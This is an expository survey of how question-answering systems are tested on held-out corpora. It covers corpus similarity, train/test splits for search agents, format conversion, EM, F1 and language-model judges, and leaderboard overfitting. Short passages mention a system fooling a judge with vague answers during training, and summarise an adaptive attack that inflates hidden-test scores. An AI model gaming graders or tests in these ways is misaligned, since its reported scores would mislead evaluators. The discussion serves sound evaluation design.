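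The best training corpus also depends on which corpora are held out. Training on SQuAD gives an average of 13.1 on the five small corpora at the bottom of the table, the lowest of the six single sources, and training on TriviaQA with snippets gives 18.7, the highest. Su and colleagues found the opposite on the six known held-out corpora of the shared task, where training on SQuAD gave much better results than training on TriviaQA or SearchQA. The two experiments used different networks and metrics, but a likelier explanation is that three of the five small corpora consist of web snippets, while none of the six in the shared task do.

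### Measuring the similarity of two corpora

Talmor and Berant turned their transfer scores into a measure of similarity. Write P₁₂ for the score of a network trained on corpus 1 and tested on corpus 2, and P₁ and P₂ for the scores of networks trained and tested on the same corpus. Then

F(1, 2) = P₁₂/P₂ + P₂₁/P₁.

Each fraction is the share of the usual score that survives the move. With SQuAD as corpus 1 and NewsQA as corpus 2,

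F = 31.8/46.0 + 60.4/78.0 = 0.691 + 0.774 = 1.47.

The same calculation gives only 0.46 for SQuAD and SearchQA, where 2 would mean that, on average, training on the other corpus works as well as training on the corpus itself. The small corpora served only as tests, so Talmor and Berant had just one fraction to use and doubled it. They then drew a map with these values as attracting forces between corpora. The trivia corpora with web snippets formed one group, and the corpora with crowdworkers' questions formed another. WikiHop and DROP lay far from most of the rest.

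The measure does not show differences between the two directions of transfer. A network trained on HotpotQA keeps 70% of the usual score on SQuAD, but one trained on SQuAD keeps only 49% on HotpotQA. The measure also depends on the network used. With DocQA, an older network that lacks BERT's pretraining, SQuAD and NewsQA have a similarity of 1.26.

Replacing DocQA with BERT raised the score on SQuAD after training on NewsQA from 41.9 to 60.4, but raised the score on SearchQA after training on TriviaQA's snippets only from 38.5 to 39.2. Part of that difference probably comes from BERT's pretraining text, which included Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages. Comparing a held-out corpus of Wikipedia passages only with the question-answering corpora used for training therefore overstates how new it is to BERT.

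A test designer can use such a measure to pick corpora near to or far from the training data. Failure on a near corpus is easy to interpret, because the system has already trained on something similar and the likely causes are few, but near corpora are a weak test of generality. Success on a far corpus is more impressive, though failure is harder to explain. DROP, which includes arithmetic, is an extreme case. BERT reached only 17.9 on it even after training on its span questions. Including both kinds seems safest, provided the designer reports the separate scores as well as the average.

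### Changing only the text

Distance combines several differences between corpora into one number. Talmor and Berant isolated one of these differences, the kind of text, by using *TriviaQA*, which pairs the same questions with Google snippets, Bing snippets and Wikipedia pages. They trained a network on each version and tested each network on all three.

| Trained on | Google snippets | Bing snippets | Wikipedia pages |
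|---|---|---|---|
| Google snippets | 60.7 | 53.6 | 43.3 |
| Bing snippets | 57.2 | 53.1 | 39.9 |
| Wikipedia pages | 48.4 | 44.6 | 50.1 |
| All three | 67.7 | 54.4 | 54.7 |

Changing the search engine between training and testing has little effect on scores. The network trained on Google snippets scores slightly higher on Bing snippets than the network trained on Bing snippets does. Training on snippets and testing on Wikipedia, or the reverse, lowers scores by 7 to 12 points, even though the questions are the same.

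Combining this with the larger table roughly separates the effects of text and question source on scores for the Wikipedia version. A network trained on that version scores 50.1 on it. Training on the same questions with Google snippets lowers the score to 43.3, and training on SearchQA, which also uses Google snippets but takes its questions from *Jeopardy!*, lowers it further to 35.4. Changing the text lowers the score by 6.8 points and changing the question source lowers it by another 7.9. The split might differ if the changes were made in the other order.

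Researchers can also build a one-factor test from scratch. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) does this with new SQuAD-style questions on Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the inputs, from concept shift, a change in how the right output depends on the input. A one-factor test can help separate the two. New passages are mainly a covariate shift, and a different convention for answer length is a concept shift.

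A test that changes only one factor requires someone to collect new questions under the old procedure. It is also weak evidence of how a system will perform when text, questions and conventions all change together, as they usually do when people put a system to a new use. Existing corpora cover those situations and don't require collecting new questions, but testers can't tell which change caused a drop in performance.

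### How many training corpora, and how much of each

When the number of training examples is fixed, mixing corpora is a good default. Talmor and Berant report that a mixture of 75,000 examples scored 3.7% below the best single source on average. That comparison favours the single sources, because the best one differed between test corpora and could only be identified by running the tests. It was TriviaQA for CQ, WikiHop and two others, and HotpotQA for DROP, and the better version of TriviaQA's text also varied. The mixture does better than any one source used for all five small corpora, averaging 20.7 compared with 18.7 for TriviaQA with snippets.

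Scores also rose when Talmor and Berant enlarged the training mixture from 37,000 to 375,000 examples. The mean over the five small corpora went from 19.1 to 22.5 points. The average gain per corpus was 26%, but most of that came from DROP, which went from 6.3 to 11.3, and the other four gained 13% on average. The network still scored far below the 36.1 it averaged when trained on the test corpora themselves, so more examples from the same five sources do not make up for a missing kind of question.

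Adding training corpora weakens the test, because it leaves fewer corpora to hold out and makes it more likely that a training corpus closely resembles a held-out one. A designer with ten corpora who trains on eight will probably see better held-out scores than one who trains on two, but those scores will be based on only two corpora.

The designer then decides how much each corpus contributes. Equal sampling, as in the mixture, stops the largest corpus from dominating what the system learns, but it requires discarding examples from large corpora or repeating those from small ones. Drawing 15,000 examples from CQ would mean repeating each of its training questions more than eleven times. Proportional sampling uses every example once, but it weights each corpus by its size, which often reflects how cheaply the makers could collect questions. Capping the number of examples from each corpus,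 as the shared task's baselines did, is a compromise.

There is little direct evidence on how much to sample from each training corpus. Longpre and colleagues got only a marginal gain from sampling less of SearchQA, and Talmor and Berant did not compare equal with proportional mixtures. Which corpora are used probably matters more than their exact shares. Controlling total size still matters when comparing corpora, because a corpus could otherwise look better just by having more examples.

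### BOSS: choosing held-out corpora because they are hard

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that researchers had picked held-out corpora by popularity, and that many of these corpora were too similar to the training data or too easy. They proposed a selection procedure and used it to build BOSS, a benchmark for five language tasks, each with one training corpus and three held-out ones.

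For extractive question answering, they started with eight candidate corpora. They wanted a large and varied training corpus and assumed that Wikipedia offers the broadest knowledge, so they chose SQuAD, the largest of three corpora they classed as Wikipedia-based. To measure similarity, they turned the passages of each corpus into vectors with a network called SimCSE, averaged the vectors within each corpus, and computed the cosine between the averages, scaled so that 100 means identical direction. They then trained T5, a pretrained text-generating network, on SQuAD and tested it on every candidate. Its F1 on SQuAD itself was 93.1.

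| Candidate | Similarity to SQuAD | F1 of T5 trained on SQuAD | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 96.3 | 51.2 | Chosen despite its similarity |
| TriviaQA | 75.7 | 73.2 | Rejected as too similar |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 64.5 | Rejected as too similar |
| HotpotQA | 73.0 | 74.1 | Rejected as too similar |
| SearchQA | 69.2 | 37.5 | Chosen |
| NewsQA | 52.0 | 63.8 | Chosen |
| SQuAD Shifts | 42.8 | 89.0 | Rejected as too easy |

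AdvQA consists of questions that people wrote about SQuAD passages to make reading systems fail. SQuAD Shifts is a set of SQuAD-style tests on other kinds of text. Yuan and colleagues kept AdvQA because its similarity to SQuAD follows from its purpose. That exception is reasonable, but it means they did not use the similarity rule to decide whether to keep AdvQA.

The similarity scores are a poor guide to difficulty. T5 scored highest on SQuAD Shifts, the least similar candidate, and second lowest on AdvQA, the most similar. Across the seven candidates, the correlation between similarity and F1 is −0.52, where one would expect a positive value, although seven corpora are too few for a precise estimate. The scores are based only on passages and don't reflect how people wrote the questions, which SQuAD Shifts keeps the same and AdvQA changes. They also differ from Talmor and Berant's transfer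 measure. SearchQA is closer to SQuAD than NewsQA is by SimCSE, but NewsQA is much closer by transfer.

If corpora are selected because a baseline does badly on them, the selection itself may explain a benchmark's finding that systems do badly on unseen corpora. Readers can use the scores for all the candidate corpora to check how far this is true.

T5 averages 50.8 on the three chosen corpora, a drop of 42.3 points from SQuAD. On all seven candidates it averages 64.8, a drop of 28.4. Applying the similarity rule strictly, with no exception for AdvQA and no test of difficulty, would have left SearchQA, NewsQA and SQuAD Shifts, on which T5 averages 63.4, a drop of 29.7. The objection is therefore right that the selection makes the drop larger, by 13 or 14 points. But T5 scored lower on every candidate than on SQuAD, so any selection from them would have shown a drop.

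The more serious problem is that choosing corpora for T5's weaknesses skews comparisons in favour of systems with different weaknesses. Yuan and colleagues conclude that large language models are generally better than fine-tuned networks on unseen corpora. In question answering, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without examples averages 58.0 on the three held-out corpora, ahead of T5's 50.8. But the whole lead comes from SearchQA, the candidate on which T5 did worst, where text-davinci-003 scores 63.7 and T5 37.5. On the other two, T5 is ahead by 57.5 to 55.1 on average. A fair comparison would also need the other system's scores on the rejected candidates.

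Difficulty is still a reasonable criterion, because systems that all score 89 on a test are hard to tell apart. A designer who wants hard corpora can avoid much of the bias by selecting them with one system and leaving that system out of the comparison, or by using several quite different systems to judge difficulty. Reporting the scores on rejected candidates, as Yuan and colleagues did for T5, lets readers judge how much bias remains.

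### Search agents and their seven corpora

The same design is now standard for search agents, which are language models that query a search engine, read the results and then answer. Unlike reading comprehension systems, these agents also have to find the passages they read.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained such agents by reinforcement learning. The model receives a reward when its final answer exactly matches the reference, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to that answer. They merged the training sets of Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested on those two corpora and five others, which they labelled out-of-domain. The five are TriviaQA; PopQA, which has questions about named entities; 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) and MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps; and Bamboogle, a set of 125 handwritten questions.

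Their best agent, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, beat a similar model that was given retrieved passages but lacked this training. Its average EM was about 13 points higher on the two training corpora and 12.5 points higher on the five held-out ones, so nearly all of the gain carried over. Although the held-out corpora had new questions and answer conventions, every test used the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia that the agent had searched in training.

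The 12.5-point average gain also depends on how one weights the corpora. *Model What Matters* (2026) lists the size of each test set, from 125 questions for Bamboogle to 14,267 for PopQA. Bamboogle makes up 0.3% of the held-out questions but accounts for over a third of the average gain, because the agent improved on it by 22.4 points. If every question counted equally, the gain would be 9.2 points. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) reduced this imbalance by sampling 512 questions from each of the six corpora besides Bamboogle.

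Several papers keep the split that Jin and colleagues used, including *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026), *Beyond Timestamps* (2026) and *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026). The first reports a merged training set of 169,615 questions. HotpotQA has 90,564 training questions according to *AgenticRag-R1* (2026), so it supplied about 53% of the merged set if all of them were included.

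Other papers divide the corpora differently. Ma and colleagues train on HotpotQA and 2Wiki, as do Ge and Huang (2026) in *PatternBloom*. *LoongReflect* (2026) uses the same pair, sampled in proportion to a filtered pool. *TRACE* (2026) trains only on HotpotQA, and *S³-R1* (2026) trains only on MuSiQue, chosen for its small size and varied multi-step questions. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) train on three corpora in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, and *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) combines four. A dash in the table means the paper does not use that corpus in this experiment.

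| Paper | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | TriviaQA | PopQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | train | train | out | out | out | out | out |
| Ma and colleagues | out | train | train | out | out | out | out |
| Ge and Huang | out | train | train | out | out | out | out |
| *LoongReflect* | out | train | train | out | out | – | out |
| *TRACE* | – | train | out | out | – | – | out |
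| *S³-R1* | – | out | out | train | – | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | – | train | train | train | – | out | out |
| *When Should Agents Think?* | train | train | train | train | out | out | out |

*LoongReflect* also holds out a corpus called FRAMES, and *S³-R1* holds out one called CoFCA. Four of the seven corpora in the table are training data in one paper and held out in another. The "out-of-distribution average" therefore covers different corpora from paper to paper, and two such averages are not comparable unless the held-out corpora match.

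### Comparing agents that trained on different corpora

The differing splits complicate comparisons between new and older agents even within a single paper. Ma and colleagues compare their agent with Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues trained on a different pair of corpora. The F1 scores are easier to interpret when grouped by which of the two agents trained on each corpus.

| Corpus | Which agent trained on it | Search-R1 | Proof-of-Use | Difference |
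|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Both | 55.9 | 54.9 | −1.0 |
| Natural Questions | Search-R1 only | 45.4 | 45.5 | +0.1 |
| 2Wiki | Proof-of-Use only | 44.6 | 68.3 | +23.7 |
| TriviaQA | Neither | 71.9 | 77.6 | +5.7 |
| MuSiQue | Neither | 26.7 | 29.0 | +2.3 |
| PopQA | Neither | 43.2 | 55.7 | +12.5 |
| Bamboogle | Neither | 56.5 | 69.5 | +13.0 |

The paper counts Natural Questions as out-of-distribution, but the older agent trained on it, so Proof-of-Use's near-tie there is a better result than it looks. An unknown part of Proof-of-Use's 23.7-point lead on 2Wiki comes from training on that corpus. The fairest comparison is on the four corpora that neither agent trained on, where Proof-of-Use leads by 8.4 points on average. That lead can't be attributed to the training method alone, since Proof-of-Use can also search the web and a knowledge graph.

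Ma and colleagues point out that Natural Questions and TriviaQA were training data for another of their baselines, DeepResearcher. *SAGE* (2026) has a similar problem with MuSiQue, which it labels an out-of-domain test although one of its baselines was trained on MuSiQue's training set. Whether a corpus is held out depends on the system being tested, so a column heading that applies the label to several systems can easily be wrong for some of them.

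Retraining every method on the same data removes the problem. Zhao and colleagues did this for four ways of rewarding search agents, using 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2Wiki. They found that 3,321 of the questions could not be answered from the usual 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which lacked the supporting documents. Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, perhaps from memory, and so was rewarded for searches that could not have found the full evidence.

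Adding the missing documents before training raised average EM by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the methods. It also changed the methods' ranking, with Search-R1 first on the completed text and third on the original. When Zhao and colleagues instead dropped the unanswerable questions from training, the choice of text made a difference of about one point at most. A designer should therefore check that the text the system will read contains the answers before adding a corpus to a training set.

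Their results also show why the held-out corpora need their own average. With Qwen3-8B and its native tool-call format, Search-R1 has the highest average over all five test corpora, 49.5. This average weights each question equally, and three of the five corpora supplied training data. On the two held-out corpora, PopQA and Bamboogle, Search-R1 ranks third of four. IGPO, which rewards each search for making the right answer more probable, ranks first if every question counts equally. If the two corpora count equally, GiGPO, which compares steps taken from similar points in different attempts, ranks first because of a 4.6-point lead on Bamboogle. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, too few to settle whether GiGPO or IGPO generalises better.

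## Putting different corpora into one format and scoring the answers

A system that answers by selecting spans from a passage cannot use a multiple-choice corpus such as RACE in its published form. Testing one system on many corpora therefore requires converting them to a common format, which changes what they test. Conversion can remove the questions that made a corpus worth including, even though the converted version keeps the same name.

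### MRQA's conversion rules

Fisch and colleagues required every answer to appear word for word in the passage. They argued that these spans are easier to score reliably than free text, and that it is easier to turn multiple-choice questions into span questions than to do the reverse, which requires inventing plausible wrong options.

Conversion removed DROP's computed answers, so D-Net's 61.5 F1 on the converted version does not show that D-Net could subtract. For RACE, Fisch and colleagues kept a question only if its correct option occurs in the passage. This removed the exam questions that word matching is least likely to solve, those whose right answer paraphrases the text.

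The MRQA organisers also joined each example's documents together and kept the first 800 tokens. This removed only 1.1% of SQuAD's examples, but other corpora have longer texts. In *ORB* (Dua, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark without this limit, DuoRC's plot summaries average 1,114 tokens, against 681 in MRQA. ORB's development set for NewsQA has 5,166 questions and MRQA's has 4,212, although MRQA's other filters may explain some of the difference. For QAST, whose lectures last about an hour, the organisers selected a section containing the answer by hand, so systems never had to find the relevant part of a lecture.

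Fisch and colleagues dropped unanswerable questions because they could not create reliable ones for corpora that had none. As a result, systems lose nothing in MRQA by always giving an answer. ORB does include questions that are mostly unanswerable, made by replacing a name in a question with another name from the passage, so that the passage usually no longer answers it. ORB's baseline could reply "no answer" and was trained on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions, yet it scored almost zero on the altered questions from all four corpora tested.

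Removing the options from RACE, TextbookQA, MCTest and BioProcess caused a different problem, because a question could then have more than one defensible answer. *UNIFIEDQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020) quotes an MCTest question, "Who was Billy?", about a boy who is "the biggest kid in our grade" and "like a king on the school yard". The options are the skinny kid, a teacher, a little kid and the big kid, and only the last fits. Without them, "a king" is also defensible but would score zero.

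The organisers filtered out questions that obviously depend on their options, such as those beginning "which of the following", and checked random examples by hand, but they give no error rate. Work on exam questions suggests that the problem is common. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues had people check which questions in two multiple-choice benchmarks were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer. More than half failed, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) applied a more lenient filter to one of the two, MMLU-Pro, and kept 7,130 of 12,032 questions. RACE may lose fewer because, unlike these exams, it has passages that narrow down the answer, but a filter for a few phrases will still miss many questions that depend on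 their options.

HotpotQA normally mixes its two relevant paragraphs with irrelevant ones, called distractors, which Fisch and colleagues removed. For Natural Questions, they kept only the part of the page that annotators had marked as sufficient to answer the question. Both were training corpora in 2019, so systems did not learn from them to ignore irrelevant paragraphs. The MRQA version of HotpotQA is also an easier held-out test than the original.

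Where a corpus supplied an answer but not its position, the organisers marked every occurrence of the answer string. If "Paris" appears five times but only one sentence supports the answer, all five count. The baseline trained on the first occurrence in each chunk, which may have nothing to do with the question. Scoring also compares strings, so a system that takes the right word from the wrong sentence gets full marks.

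### Text in, text out

Khashabi, Min and colleagues avoided most of these losses by using a text-generating network. Their system, UnifiedQA, takes the question, any options and any passage, in that order, as one piece of text and writes the answer. The input contains no label for the format. They trained the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 on eight corpora that cover four formats: extractive, multiple choice, yes/no, and free text, where the answer need not be a span.

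They then tested it on twelve corpora it had not trained on, alongside four versions that had each trained on a single format. Corpora with names ending in "CS" are contrast sets, in which experts altered the original corpus's examples to break its usual patterns. They scored answers to each corpus with its standard metric.

| Unseen corpus | Its format | Trained on that format only | Best single-format system | UnifiedQA |
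|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | Extractive | 58.7 | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| Quoref | Extractive | 64.7 | 68.2 (free text) | 63.5 |
| Quoref-CS | Extractive | 53.3 | 58.0 (multiple choice) | 55.3 |
| ROPES | Extractive | 43.4 | 61.0 (multiple choice) | 67.0 |
| ROPES-CS | Extractive | 29.4 | 44.4 (multiple choice) | 45.5 |
| DROP | Free text | 30.7 | 30.7 | 32.5 |
| DROP-CS | Free text | 36.8 | 37.2 (multiple choice) | 40.1 |
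| QASC | Multiple choice | 67.9 | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple choice | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.2 |
| NP-BoolQ | Yes/no | 79.1 | 79.1 | 81.3 |
| BoolQ-CS | Yes/no | 78.6 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| MultiRC | Yes/no | 91.7 | 91.7 | 59.9 |

UnifiedQA wins on nine of the twelve corpora, but many of the wins are small. The paper lists 95% margins of error for a single score on eight of those nine, and UnifiedQA's lead is larger than the margin on only three: ROPES, DROP and NP-BoolQ. NP-BoolQ and BoolQ-CS are only loosely "unseen", because they are altered versions of BoolQ, a training corpus. The questions in QASC and CommonsenseQA come without a passage, so they test knowledge more than reading.

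UnifiedQA averages 60.7, and the best single-format system, trained on free text, averages 45.8. But that system scores 27.2 on the yes/no questions of NP-BoolQ, where random guessing would get about half right, evidently because it often gave answers other than "yes" or "no". If each corpus is instead answered by the system trained on its format, the average is 59.2, and UnifiedQA leads by about 1.6 points. Without MultiRC the lead would be 4.6 points, most of it from ROPES and its contrast set.

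Khashabi, Min and colleagues say that single-format training wins only when the training and test corpora are very similar, giving SQuAD and Quoref as an example. Their scores don't support that example, because the system trained on SQuAD and SQuAD 2.0 got 64.7 on Quoref, behind both the free-text system (68.2) and the multiple-choice system (67.9). The explanation fits MultiRC better, where a system trained only on yes/no questions beat UnifiedQA by 32 points.

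A further experiment shows how much scores depend on having seen a format in training. Leaving BoolQ out of training lowered the score on it from 90.2 to 8.3, far below chance. Leaving out SQuAD 2.0 lowered the score on it from 89.6 to 47.3, even though the original SQuAD was still in the training set. These drops are weak evidence about reading, because the systems had no examples of answering "yes" or "no" in the first case, or of declining to answer in the second. A held-out corpus in a new format mostly tests whether the system can guess the format, unless the prompt explains it.

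In *UNIFIEDQA-v2*, Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi (2022) extended the training set from eight corpora to 20, including eight of the twelve that had served as unseen tests. On a new collection of unseen corpora, the new version scored an average of 1.7 to 4.5 points higher than the first, depending on the size of the network. The largest network gained 3.0 points, more than a third of which came from one corpus, ReCoRD, where its score rose from 49.6 to 76.1. They say it is unclear whether such gains reflect better understanding or "mere memorizing of common questions".

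ORB, by contrast, converts very little. It is a server that scores a system on seven corpora, keeping DROP's computed answers, SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions and each corpus's official metric. It excludes multiple choice. ORB is a fair test of breadth, but a good score doesn't show that a system generalises to unseen corpora, because ORB sets no rules for training and the system may have trained on all seven. ORB's own baseline trained on all seven and still reached only 21.9 F1 on DROP. The official metrics also differ, so an overall average wouldn't be meaningful.

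### How exact match and F1 exaggerate a drop

Conversion leaves each corpus its own answer convention, so a system can still lose points for "American businessman" where the reference is "businessman". By ORB's count, the average answer has 1.2 words in ROPES, 1.5 in DROP, 4.0 in SQuAD and 5.1 in NewsQA. Suppose the reference has r words and a system returns all of them plus k more. Recall is 1 and precision is r/(r + k), so

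F1 = 2r / (2r + k).

A five-word answer that contains a one-word reference gets a token-level F1 of 2/(2 + 4) = 0.33, and so does a one-word answer taken from a five-word reference.

In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) collected over 23,000 human ratings of answers to SQuAD questions. Raters accepted an answer if it conveyed at least the information in the reference and added nothing misleading. They accepted 55% of the answers that were not exact matches. F1 can give equivalent answers a score of 0, as it does for "Napoleon" against "Napoleon's" and "0.5–1.4 m" against "50–140 cm". It can also give a high score to a different claim, such as 0.84 for "P is not equal to NP" against "NP is not equal to co-NP".

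On average, though, F1 was close to human judgement for these systems. XLNet scored 88.6 EM, 94.2 F1 and 96.7 by human judgement, and the older BiDAF scored 71.6, 80.8 and 83.3. Both had trained on SQuAD and so had learned its conventions. SQuAD also supplies about three reference answers per question, and when Bulian and colleagues used only one, F1 fell by about 7.5 points for every system. Many corpora have only one reference answer per question, so a system can lose several points when it is moved from SQuAD to one of them, even if it reads equally well and follows the same conventions.

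The gap between EM and F1 grows with the number of partial matches, so a wide gap is a rough warning that EM may be marking correct answers wrong. The gap is 5.6 points for XLNet on SQuAD. For Delphi, which is also built on XLNet, it averages 11.3 points over MRQA's twelve held-out corpora. Some of those partial matches are wrong answers, so we can't use the gap to estimate how many correct answers were marked wrong.

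### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a language model whether an answer agrees with the reference answer. The most detailed test of this on reading comprehension is in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Eight open-weight models each answered about 1,000 questions from each of four corpora: Quoref, DROP, HotpotQA and 2Wiki. Two of the researchers then labelled the models' answers to 200 questions by hand. They discarded 39 because the reference answer was wrong, leaving 161 questions and 1,288 answers.

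The table gives the average correlation with the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Scoring method | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
| EM | 0.22 |
| F1, counting 0.5 or more as correct | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as judge | 0.85 |

Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.3 raised F1's correlation only to 0.45. Removing the passage from the judge's prompt raised Qwen's correlation to 0.91, perhaps because a judge rarely needs the passage to compare two short answers.

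The figure of 0.22 probably makes EM look worse than it is. Llama 3.1 70B has no exact matches in the hand-labelled sample, but in the full experiment it matched exactly on 61.0% of Quoref questions and 34.2% of DROP questions. A random sample would have included dozens of its exact matches, so this one seems heavily skewed towards questions on which EM fails. The prompt also lacked a line requesting short answers, which might have helped EM a good deal.

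Even so, the results on DROP are a strong argument against relying on EM alone for models that write freely.

| Model | EM | F1 | Accepted by the Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.1 | 27.1 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 13.9 | 25.6 | 78.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 45.6 | 56.0 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.2 | 50.8 | 83.3 |

The small Qwen model scores higher than one ten times its size on both EM and F1, and Gemma scores higher than Llama. The judge ranks both pairs the other way round. Ho and colleagues give examples of what goes wrong, such as a model answering "93.5%" where the reference is "93.5".

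Judges make their own errors. Qwen's verdicts had a correlation with human verdicts of 0.90 on numbers but 0.35 on occupations, although the occupations figure is based on 72 answers. When asked which profession two people shared, one model listed five, including actor and singer. The reference answer was "actor", and the judge accepted the list but the human did not. Ho and colleagues also tested whether judges favour their own answers and report no such bias. That is a little too strong for Llama 3.1 8B. In 5.8% of the cases without an exact match, it accepted its own answer when six other judges all rejected it. For the other three models they tested, the figure was below 1%.

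A judge can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, a language-model judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge rejected 10.8% that people accepted and accepted 0.9% that people rejected, so GPT-4o scored 62.1% by the judge and 72.0% by the raters. A hand-labelled sample makes it possible to correct for this. If the judge accepts a share s of correct answers and rejects a share t of wrong ones, then a system whose true accuracy is p gets the score

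q = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − t), so p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

Here s is 61.2/72.0 = 0.85 and t is 27.1/28.0 = 0.97, so measured differences between systems shrink to s + t − 1, or 82%, of their true size. The correction is valid only for answers on which the judge has these same values of s and t. If the judge is strict on legal answers and lenient on occupations, estimating s and t requires a separate sample for each corpus, and ideally for each style of system.

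The judge should have the reference answer. On a set of mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3's agreement with a rule-based checker, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.98 when it compared answers with the reference and 0.72 when it had to judge them without one. On the two exam benchmarks, over 80% of the errors that strong models made without a reference were wrong answers accepted as right. They did not test whether a system could fool the judge with vague or multiple answers, which is a real risk if anyone uses the judge's verdicts to train the system.

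Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation and found that 61 used automatic scoring, but only 14 of those had validated it against human judgments. In their own experiments, on questions without passages, exact match was among the worst scoring methods. ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, went from mediocre to good when they lowered the threshold for counting an answer as correct from 0.3 to 0.1. The best threshold may also differ between corpora.

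### A procedure for conversion and scoring

1. Convert the corpora with written rules, and count how many questions each rule removes from each corpus. Publish the counts and give the converted version its own name, such as "DROP, span questions only", so that nobody compares its scores with those on the original.

2. Check at least 100 converted questions per corpus by hand, looking for wrong references, missing evidence and more than one defensible answer. If 10 of 100 are faulty, the true rate is probably between about 5% and 17%. Check some unconverted questions as well, since the 39 bad references that Ho and colleagues found in 200 questions were in the original corpora.

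3. Tell the system what form of answer the corpus expects, or show it a few invented examples, and use the same wording for every system. When comparing scores with a corpus that has several references per question, also compute F1 with one reference chosen at random.

4. Score every answer both by EM and F1 and by a language model that has the reference, and label a sample from each corpus by hand to measure the judge's errors. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of document understanding, reports both kinds of score: the judge's as the main result, because overlap measures penalise wordy models, and EM and F1 because anyone can reproduce them exactly. If a drop on a held-out corpus is large by F1 and small by a judge that agrees with the human labels, most of it comes from the style of the answers.

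## Keeping the test hidden and limiting its reuse

Developers can overfit to a held-out corpus without training on any of its examples. If they score twenty versions of a system on the corpus and keep the best, they have used its answers to choose a version. Organisers can limit this overfitting by hiding part of the test and restricting how often anyone gets a score.

### Hiding answers, questions or names

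Contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, usually hide only the answers. Participants download the test inputs and upload their predictions, so they can read the questions, and a determined team could answer them by hand. If the organizers also hide the questions, developers have to submit the system itself. If they hide the identity of the corpus too, developers can't study its conventions or look for similar training data.

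Fisch and colleagues hid the identity of six MRQA corpora, but other researchers had already published all six, so a team that guessed TREC was among them could have looked at it in advance. The test was protected mostly because teams didn't know which of many published corpora to prepare for. The organisers took test questions from each corpus's original test split first, then from its training and development splits when that ran out. Some hidden questions may therefore have been public for years with their answers.

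Teams submitted their systems through CodaLab, a platform where the organisers could run them. Each submission started a small local server. According to the task's repository, MRQA, the organisers' script sent this server one passage at a time with its questions and collected the predictions. The organisers kept the passages and asked each team for a single system.

Outsiders can't check a hidden test's labels, study a system's errors on it or search it for overlap with the training corpora. If a hidden corpus has as many faulty reference answers as Ho and colleagues found in public ones, only its organisers can find them. The organisers can partly make up for this by publishing their own label checks and overlap counts, along with a few sample questions that they then drop from the test.

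Questions are also harder to keep hidden from the developer of a commercial language model. CodaLab ran submitted systems where the test data was stored, but a model that runs only on its developer's servers has to receive the questions there. Unless the developer agrees not to keep the questions, they may no longer be new to that company after the first test.

### How much choosing the best inflates a score

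Suppose twenty systems would each get 60% exact match on an endless supply of similar questions, and an organiser tests them on 1,500. The standard error of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,500) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 points.

The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best-scoring of the twenty equally good systems will therefore look about 1.87 × 1.26 = 2.4 points too good.

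Averaging over twelve such corpora divides the standard error by √12, which reduces the inflation to 0.7 points. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, in points.

| Equally good systems | One corpus of 220 questions | One of 1,500 | One of 10,000 | Twelve of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.7 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

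Adding questions reduces the inflation a lot, while the number of systems affects it less than one might expect. With MRQA's actual corpus sizes, the inflation for twenty systems would be 1.0 point instead of 0.7, because the two smallest corpora, BioProcess and QAST, contribute over half of the variance.

These figures assume that the systems' sampling errors are independent. In practice, systems tend to fail on the same hard questions, and shared luck doesn't help one system beat another. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), so 2.4 points becomes 1.7. The inflation also shrinks if some systems really are better than others.

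Developers who use each score to decide what to try next can inflate their results much faster. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a test with two possible answers per question. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and takes their majority answer to each question. With 4,000 hidden answers and 400 random submissions, the majority answers should score about 57% on those questions and 50% on any others.

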